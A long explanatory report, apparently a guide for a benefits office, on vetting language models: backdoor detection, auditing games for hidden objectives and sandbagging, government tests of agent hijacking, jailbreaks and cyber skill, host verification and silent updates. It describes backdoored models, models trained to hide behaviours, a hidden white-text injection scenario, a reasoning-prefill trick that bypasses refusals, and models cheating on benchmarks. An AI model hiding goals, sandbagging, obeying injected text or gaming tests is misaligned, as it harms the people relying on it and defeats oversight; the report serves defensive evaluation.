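IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, the largest public effort to detect backdoors, in 2020. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from others and can't see the training data. The office would also be unable to see the training data for most open-weight models.

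The teams ended up with two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, but its performance fell as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful. Microsoft's scanner is a version of it that uses memorised text to narrow the search.

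Detectors repeatedly overfitted to the examples used to build them. In one round on large language models, four detectors perfectly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. The same change made only a small difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. It is therefore hard to judge from a detector's score how well it would find backdoors unlike those in the test. Less reliable triggers matter because an attacker whose trigger will appear in hundreds of files may not need it to work every time.

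Clean models also caused problems, because some had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts much as if someone had planted them. An alarm may therefore indicate a real but unintended weakness. The office would still want to know about it, but should be slow to accuse the developer of sabotage.

Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the rest of the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) help explain why. They studied models with a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Some internal features responded to the trigger almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, elsewhere in the model, had more effect on it. A specialist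 can therefore find where a model recognises a trigger without finding what she would have to change. If she confirms a backdoor, the office would do better to choose another model than to pay for a repair.

### How much the weights help without the training data

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access makes more kinds of examination possible. With the weights, auditors can also study a model's internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to reveal hidden behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, but leaves open when auditors need more.

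In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game whose results seem to strongly support white-box access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which had neither, did not.

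But the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, whereas someone examining an open-weight model usually has only the weights. The methods that led to the objective included searching that data, studying the model's internal activity and testing its behaviour. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game can't show how a team with the weights alone would have done.

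In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that position. They gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator without access to the training data then examined each model using various tools. Using ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many openings for the tested model to continue, and it used only the tested model's outputs.

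Tools that examined internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder form of training against confessing it. The tools made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations, and tools that helped with easy models often made the investigator worse at hard ones.

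This suggests that the training data contributed a good deal to the teams' success in Marks's game, but it isn't conclusive, because human specialists might learn more from the same weights than the investigator in *AuditBench* did. That investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had given it.

Investigators can also do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes an exercise run by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. One team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two, and could examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another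 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Internal activity was more informative than the models' answers, but the odd habits set off false alarms.

These results support a modest version of Casper and colleagues' position. Someone with the weights can run every black-box test, including some that a closed provider may not allow, such as making the model continue raw text outside a conversation. Neither Microsoft's scanner nor the method of comparing two models would work without the weights. But access to the weights doesn't make an investigation likely to succeed, and it is less useful without the training data.

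The data can mislead as well. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker could delete the harmful examples after training. Someone who reads only the data could also report a backdoor that the model barely learned, if at all. The training data for the Apertus models includes 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that pair a trigger with replies in German. When Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on the released models, the trigger didn't reliably work, perhaps because there were so few examples.

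### Whether some backdoors are impossible to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier by either of two particular methods can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect, even with the complete weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Both methods produce much simpler systems than language models, so the proof doesn't show that Kimi or Apertus could contain such a backdoor. But it does mean that nobody can assume enough inspection will always find a backdoor.

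*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples. The attacker's training has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. So an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

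This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. The office has no such examples for a model it has just downloaded. Kaneko's proof is about working out what sets off a backdoor, not discovering whether there is one. It also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads an altered model could try to add.

### What a clean scan is worth

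Suppose that 1% of the models the office might download have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These figures are invented to show how to interpret a scan. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would not. The table shows what the scanner would report, and how that would change if the backdoors were hidden well enough that it detected only 10% of them.

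| Backdoors detected | Result of scan | Models with a backdoor | Clean models | Chance that a model with this result has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Alarm | 80 | 495 | About 14% |
| 80% | No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | About 0.2% |
| 10% | Alarm | 10 | 495 | About 2% |
| 10% | No alarm | 90 | 9,405 | About 0.95% |

At the better detection rate, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%, a worthwhile reduction. At the worse rate, the chance stays close to 1%. The office can't tell which rate applies, because that depends on how well an unknown attacker has hidden the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner achieved 88% on fixed replies that nobody had tried to hide, so that figure is probably too optimistic for a skilled attacker.

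The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan depends as much on the starting estimate as on the scanner. That estimate may need to be higher for a model that a stranger has altered. If the office started at 20%, a clean scan would reduce the chance to 5% at the better detection rate, but only to about 19% at the worse one. At the worse rate, the office would still be relying mainly on what it knew about the stranger.

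An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is easier to follow up than a clean result because it comes with a suspected phrase to test. Most alarms in the table are false, even at the better detection rate, so the office shouldn't reject a useful model because of one. Instead, the specialist can insert the phrase into some test files and compare the summaries with those of the same files without it. If medical evidence disappears whenever the phrase is present, she has found a serious fault, whoever caused it.

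She could run a different scanner. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team. If two scanners each caught 80% of backdoors and made their mistakes independently, a model that passed both would have less than a 0.05% chance of containing a backdoor. If each caught only 10%, the chance would still be about 0.9%.

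## Testing what the model does

In a behavioural test, someone gives a model inputs and checks its outputs. The benefits office could run old case files through the model and have an experienced caseworker compare each summary with its file. If one summary left out a doctor's letter, that would prove the model can make this mistake. A large sample would show roughly how often it does so on similar files, though no number of good summaries can prove that the next one will be good. Running a second model on the same files would show which does better.

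### What open weights add to testing

The office could also test a closed model, but the provider would see the test files and could refuse to serve a tester it disliked. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nobody's permission and can rerun the test on the same copy.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, has tested several Chinese models in this way. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST now lists it as CAISSI. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, finishing about three weeks after the release. It first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up properly. It also warned that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's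 own service or another company's.

Without a model's weights, testers may be unable to run all their tests, as happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together after Moonshot AI launched it but before the weights were due out. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on other open models once its weights were public.

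### Risks to the person using the model

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight.

For the benefits office, the most relevant results concern agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, to try to make it follow them instead of its user's. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their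 users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, since rates of 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both produce it.

GLM-5.2 did much better the following summer. CAISI had built a private test, HijackEval, in which agents work through invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever had worked best against each model in a preliminary round. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Because a developer can train a model to resist public attacks, CAISI also used a program that kept devising new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence.

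A case file contains many documents written by outsiders. Someone could add a line to a letter, in white text on a white page, telling the model to report a lower income. A model that only writes summaries couldn't send phishing emails, but it might still follow that instruction. HijackEval doesn't measure this, so the office would need to plant similar instructions in its own test files.

CAISI also tested for political censorship. According to Tom's Hardware, there was no standard test for this, so CAISI made its own. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.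 Testing only in English would have made the model seem fairly uncensored.

Few benefit claims involve Chinese politics, though a refugee's file might include a letter about why she left China. Summarising such a letter is a different task from answering questions, which is what CAISI asked the models to do. But the difference between languages matters for almost any test the office might run. If some claimants write in Polish or Arabic, good results on English letters don't show that the model reads theirs properly.

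### Risks to other people

Many of CAISI's other findings concern how people could use a model to harm others. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on known software flaws but had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads it can alter it so that it stops refusing.

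The joint test of Kimi K3 measured its ability to attack computer systems. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never ran code of its choice, which the most capable models did on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The other part used a simulated company network with 32 steps between the first foothold and full control. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

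A caseworker is unlikely to ask a summariser for malware, so the office can learn almost nothing about its summaries from these findings. They matter to the people whom other users might attack, and to governments deciding how to respond to such models. The office could legitimately object to using a model that helps criminals, but that is a separate concern from whether the model will fail claimants. If the office later used the same model in a public chatbot, it would have to deal with jailbreaks itself.

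### How far to trust the tester

It would be naive to treat CAISI's reports as disinterested, because CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI ran the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

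But the centre has also published results that don't suit its government. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but when CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An evaluator that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left that out, along with GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

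Developers have interests too. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical model that psychologists use for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the assumed chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model with a similar ability and checks its release date. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included. A single ability score also hides uneven results. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but did much worse on a private software test.

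CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good safeguard against picking the ones that make a rival look bad. But the chart it used to contrast its findings with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The full table on the same page gives a fairer comparison.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the most pointed criticism of the 2025 evaluation, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. That is a useful correction for anyone who took Lutnick's remarks to mean that DeepSeek was spying on its users. But it doesn't answer the hijacking result, which was about agents obeying a third party's instructions, because a model without malicious code or backdoors can still be easy to trick.

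Companies also test their competitors' models. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers believe it. It would be more credible if someone without a competing product confirmed it.

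Open weights make that kind of confirmation easier, but testers can still make it hard. CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers can't train their models on the questions, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning those tests. Comparisons can also be uncheckable when some of the models are unnamed. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that this was true of the leading American models in the joint test, which averaged 76.2% on the benchmark where Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it again, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without knowing which American models the two institutes used.

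Japan's AI Safety Institute repeated the ExploitBench test on GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model at first scored only 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The institute then read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. Z.ai had reported about 8.70 and CAISI about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute allowed one.

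The three organisations have quite different interests, so their rough agreement is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is capable at this task. The repeat cost only an estimated $679 in usage fees. But the first score was wrong by a factor of almost 14, and a tester who wanted to show that the model was harmless or just incompetent could have stopped there. The Japanese institute cautions that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks it.

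Scores can also be too high. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle by looking up the answer online. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating too. The office should ask any tester whether someone read the logs.

These repeats mostly concern hacking. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rerun of CAISI's hijacking or censorship tests, which matter more to the office. A university or a city could run its own hijacking test with AgentDojo, a free tool from ETH Zurich that CAISI has used on a Claude model. AgentDojo simulates agents at work in four settings, including an office workspace and a bank.

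### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the office draws 3,000 old files at random, checks every summary and finds no serious omission. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 good summaries in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% at a failure rate of 0.1%, and smaller at any higher rate. So the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests quickly gives nearly the same answer.

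The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1% will pass this test by luck at most one time in 20. The chance that the office's model has a failure rate below 0.1% also depends on what the office had reason to expect beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate that the office can rule out, with 95% confidence | Bad summaries a year at that rate, in 10,000 files |
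|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 1 |

Even after a perfect result on 3,000 files, up to ten claimants a year could still lose evidence. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to compare each summary with its file, the test also takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work.

Government evaluations often use far fewer tests. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on any of 41 tasks, which rules out only success rates above about 7% on tasks of that kind. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Although that estimate is imprecise, the comparison with the American models is still informative because the difference was so large.

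Evaluators can easily mistake dependent results for independent ones. If the office summarised each of 300 files ten times, it would have 3,000 summaries. But if the model always handles a given file in the same way, the repeats add no information, and the office can rule out only failure rates above 1%. NIST argues in its guidance that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results, which would force them to state assumptions such as independence.

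The more serious limit is that the 0.1% applies only to files like those in the test. Suppose again that a backdoor makes the model omit medical evidence whenever a certain phrase appears, and that one old file in a million contains the phrase. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including such a file. The clean result limits only the overall failure rate, and if the model failed on every file containing the phrase, that rate would be one in a million, far below 0.1%.

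That isn't reassuring, because the attacker knows the phrase and can change the share by deciding when to use it. If he puts it into 200 letters next year, 200 summaries will omit medical evidence, and the test won't have detected the problem. Random sampling works for payslips because claimants don't choose their payslips to defeat the model.

New kinds of file cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose the government introduces a disability form after the office runs its test, and the form appears in 2% of next year's files. The test results put no upper bound on how often the model misreads this form. If the model misread it half the time, 100 of the year's 10,000 summaries would be wrong, ten times as many as the office thought it had ruled out.

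The test provides some assurance about rare kinds of file, but less than the headline figure suggests. If 1% of the 3,000 test files were handwritten, the test included only 30 of them, and a clean result on 30 files rules out only failure rates above 9.5%. The office could learn more by deliberately choosing 300 handwritten files and 300 in each of the main languages its claimants use. When a new form arrives, the office could test the model on a few hundred examples before relying on the summaries.

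## Checking modified, hosted and updated versions

Every test of a model examines one copy, running with particular software and settings. Suppose the benefits office has found a model that summarised 3,000 old files without a serious omission, and a specialist has scanned its weights for backdoors. Those results protect claimants only if the model that summarises their files next year behaves like the one that passed. By then the office might be using a model file that someone has altered, a hosting company's compressed copy, or a closed model that its developer has since updated.

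### Matching a file to the evidence

The office can easily check whether the files it downloaded are the same ones a testing institute tested. A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single one of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. If the institute publishes the hashes of the files it tested, the office can run the same function on its own download. If the hashes match, the office has the same files.

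A hash copied from the download page gives less protection, because anyone who could replace the file there could probably replace the hash too. A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The office still has to get the public key from a source that an impostor doesn't control, and the signature is worthless if someone has stolen the secret key.

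Neither check is evidence that the model is good. Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, could have shown her patients a genuine passport, which would have proved who she was but not that she was qualified. Jia Tan was an official maintainer of xz and could have validly signed the release containing the backdoor. The anonymous uploader of the letter-summarising model could sign it too, but the office would then know only that any later files signed with the same key came from the same unknown person.

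Comparing hashes also shows only whether two files are identical, not how they differ. A compressed copy that behaves almost identically to the original gets a different hash, and so does a copy with a backdoor. Nobody can tell from the hashes which is which.

Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently, for example if their chat templates differ. A chat template is a small file that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned during training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the near-perfect tool use of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It advises people to use copies of the model that include particular corrections to the template. The office should therefore record the hash of every file, including the template, along with the software version, the settings and its own instructions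 to the model.

### Testing a hosted copy

A hosting company's customer can't compute the hash of a file on someone else's machine. If the weights are public, though, an auditor can compare what the host's copy writes with what the published weights write. Comparing single answers won't work, because services usually choose each token partly at random, and the same model can answer the same question in many ways. The auditor has to compare two collections of answers, using what statisticians call a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a cheap way to do this:

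1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. She runs the published weights herself and collects about ten answers to each prompt. She then collects the same number from the host, asking for the same settings.
3. She scores how alike two answers to the same prompt are by lining them up and counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
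4. She averages this score over pairs of answers from the published weights (A), over pairs from the host (B), and over pairs with one answer from each (C). The difference between the two models is A + B − 2C.
5. She finds out how large a difference chance alone could produce by repeatedly drawing two collections from the published weights and comparing them. If the host's difference is larger than 99% of these, she concludes that the host is serving something else.

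Suppose two answers from the published weights match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the host match at 15, and an answer from the weights matches one from the host at 11. The difference is 12 + 15 − 2 × 11 = 5. If the host were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 12 and the difference would be about zero.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had changed themselves, for example by compressing them. With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected a median of 77.4% of the changes. It almost always detected a swap to a different model, but it missed about a quarter of swaps within the Llama family.

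In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. A service passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or a common version with half the precision. Eleven matched neither. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

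One test prompt was the start of a paragraph about a book of interviews with horror film-makers. Meta's weights continued it with varying publishers and dates, while Perplexity's three sample answers all gave St. Martin's Press, 1988. By the test's measure, Perplexity's copy of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

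The companies have had more than two years to change their services, so these results are a poor guide to choosing a host today. A mismatch also doesn't show that a service is worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the differences and scores on a programming test.

A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, honest hosts choose their own default instructions, penalties for repetition and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token), usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with a single setup of her own can mistake these choices for a swapped model. A low temperature would produce repetitive answers like Perplexity's, although Gao and colleagues had asked every service for the same temperature. A low temperature might suit a benefits office, which doesn't need variety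 in its summaries, but the office would want to know about it.

A dishonest host can be much harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Gao's measure is a squared distance, so a host that swapped a tenth of its answers would produce only a hundredth of the difference that a complete swap would. In the benefits office, a tenth would still mean 1,000 summaries a year from a model nobody there had chosen. *API-TAIL* proposes a test that requires the model's weights. The auditor scores each answer by how likely the published model was to write it, after allowing for temperature, and looks for a group of unusually unlikely answers.

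*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests an audit needs. If a host diverts a share ε of requests to another model, and each diverted answer shows a telltale sign with probability q, an auditor must send about ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests to keep the risk of seeing no such sign below δ. If the host diverts 10% of requests and 20% of the diverted answers show a sign, about 150 requests would keep that risk below 5%. But q may be tiny. For compressed copies of the same model, it varied with the model and the prompts, and answers from the promised model can look suspicious too. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also questions whether outputs alone can identify a model, because similar models can behave very similarly.

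A host could also recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be harder to evade than earlier methods. The office can also take the simple precaution of using invented case files as prompts, since these look like its ordinary work.

The worst recent results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 services that resold access to well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These results are a good reason for a city to avoid unofficial resellers, but the failure rate can't be generalized to established hosting companies, which have far more to lose if they cheat.

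### Moonshot's check on its hosts

Developers of open models also have reasons to worry about hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users of Kimi K2 Thinking kept reporting strange test scores. Many cases involved wrong settings, but when the company compared other hosts with its own service, it found widespread differences. The company complains that the more openly it releases weights, and the more companies run them, the less control it has over quality. Users who get bad answers can't tell whether to blame the model or the host.

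Moonshot responded by publishing a set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. One confirms that the host applies the required settings. Others test whether the service can read text in images, call outside tools correctly, and solve competition mathematics problems. These problems need very long answers, which reveal memory faults and damage from compression that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and has promised a public table of their results.

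These checks show what has gone wrong, so they are more useful to a customer than a finding that two services differ. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is testing its competitors. Its earlier check, which EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts, compares other hosts' tool calls with those from Moonshot's service, which it treats as the standard. Anyone who doubts that standard can run the published weights and make a new one. A host could also handle the published test questions more carefully than other requests, so a good result is better evidence against accidental faults than against cheating.

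The office could avoid much of this trouble by running its 3,000 files through the hosted service. That would give it direct evidence about the service, whatever model was behind it. It would still need to know if the service changed, and which model the service used before relying on anyone else's evidence, such as a backdoor scan of the published weights.

Hardware attestation could eventually make this easier. Some processors can compute a hash of the software and weights loaded into a protected part of the machine, and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer then compares the hash with that of the published files. This only works if the host offers the service and the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Like any matching hash, a successful attestation shows which model is running but not how good it is. Cryptographers have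 developed another method, in which the host sends a mathematical proof with each answer. However, Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a model with 68 million weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 41,000 times as many weights.

### Silent updates

Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare it with, but they can check whether the service has changed over time. The office could collect answers to a fixed set of prompts in March and again in June, then run the same two-sample test.

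Cheaper methods allow more frequent checks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token from a service and record the probability the model gave to each candidate token. By averaging these probabilities over repeated requests, they can detect a change as small as one extra training step, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, only some services provide the probabilities.

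*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without them by using prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied. At temperature T, a service raises the ratio of two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose a model gives "March" a 51% chance and "May" 49%. At a temperature of 0.01, it will write "March" about 98% of the time. If an update shifts the balance to 49% and 51%, it will write "May" about 98% of the time. A customer can therefore detect a very slight change by repeating one short question. In tests on 131 services from 34 providers, the method found such prompts for most of the models.

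Providers often make changes without notice to improve safety, cut costs or alter their equipment, and these changes don't have to involve the weights. For example, in three incidents on X in 2025, altered instructions for the chatbot Grok went live because of rogue employees or bad updates.

The office can detect a change without knowing whether its summaries have got worse. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem "update opacity", a term Hatherley had coined earlier. It occurs when expert users can't work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish several causes. Nobody may have recorded what changed, the user may not be able to reach the record in time, or the record may be too technical for her to use.

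Ferrario and Hatherley propose tracking a system's performance on several dimensions and telling each group of users when a change that matters to them passes a threshold. The more obvious remedies have drawbacks. Telling users about every change would bury the important ones, and telling them nothing would leave them relying on habits they formed with a different version. Stopping all updates would make the model less suited to the world as it changes. The EU's AI Act helps only partly, since many updates are too small to trigger a new assessment but large enough to change how people should read the outputs.

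Suppose an update to the benefits office's model improves the average summary but makes the model worse at reading handwriting. Caseworkers who have learned that the summaries are safe to skim need one sentence telling them to read handwritten letters themselves, while the technical staff need the version number and the test results.

The proposal is sensible, but its success depends on who sets the thresholds. A provider with millions of customers doesn't know that handwriting matters to this office, and may never measure performance on it. The office would do better to ask for notice of every new version, rerun its own tests, and decide for itself what to tell caseworkers. A contract could require the provider to keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

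An office with its own copy of an open model can keep using it unchanged until a replacement passes its checks. But the office can also cause update opacity if its technicians install a new release without telling the caseworkers.

### Repairing a model

A user with the right to change a model can adapt it as well as keep it unchanged. The office, for example, could retrain its copy to read payslips better or to follow local benefit rules. The best-known repair of this kind concerns censorship.

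DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, avoided many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with official slogans. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1's reasoning ability in its products but, eWeek reported, said it couldn't until it had dealt with the bias and censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, retrained the model, and released the weights as R1 1776. Perplexity's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, describes the company's own test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before the retraining.

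Outsiders could check whether the retraining had stopped the refusals, because the weights were public and Perplexity also offered the model as a service. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censored and ran them on R1 1776 through Perplexity's service. The result was very clear, as R1 1776 censored none of them.

R1 1776's answers themselves were less impressive. One wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *R1dacted* also describes a way to make the original R1 answer, by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". This worked on 97.86% of the prompts, so the original model had evidently been able to discuss most of these subjects all along. GPT-4.1 judged the original model's answers more accurate than R1 1776's 58% of the time, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so 62.5% of the time.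 These figures come from AI models choosing the better of two answers, so they aren't error rates. They do suggest that someone who wanted accurate history should have tested for accuracy as well as for refusals.

In a second independent test, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. The test used a program that prompts a model to list subjects it won't discuss, checks whether it refuses them, and uses each refused subject to find more. The program was run on the model at its original precision and on a copy that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory required. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the original-precision model refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the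 8-bit copy replied that it couldn't answer.

Perplexity had evaluated the original-precision version, but an engineer there confirmed that its public service was running the 8-bit one. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* may have found no censorship because it tested after the fix or tested the larger model. The censorship may have returned because retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them erased some of the changes.

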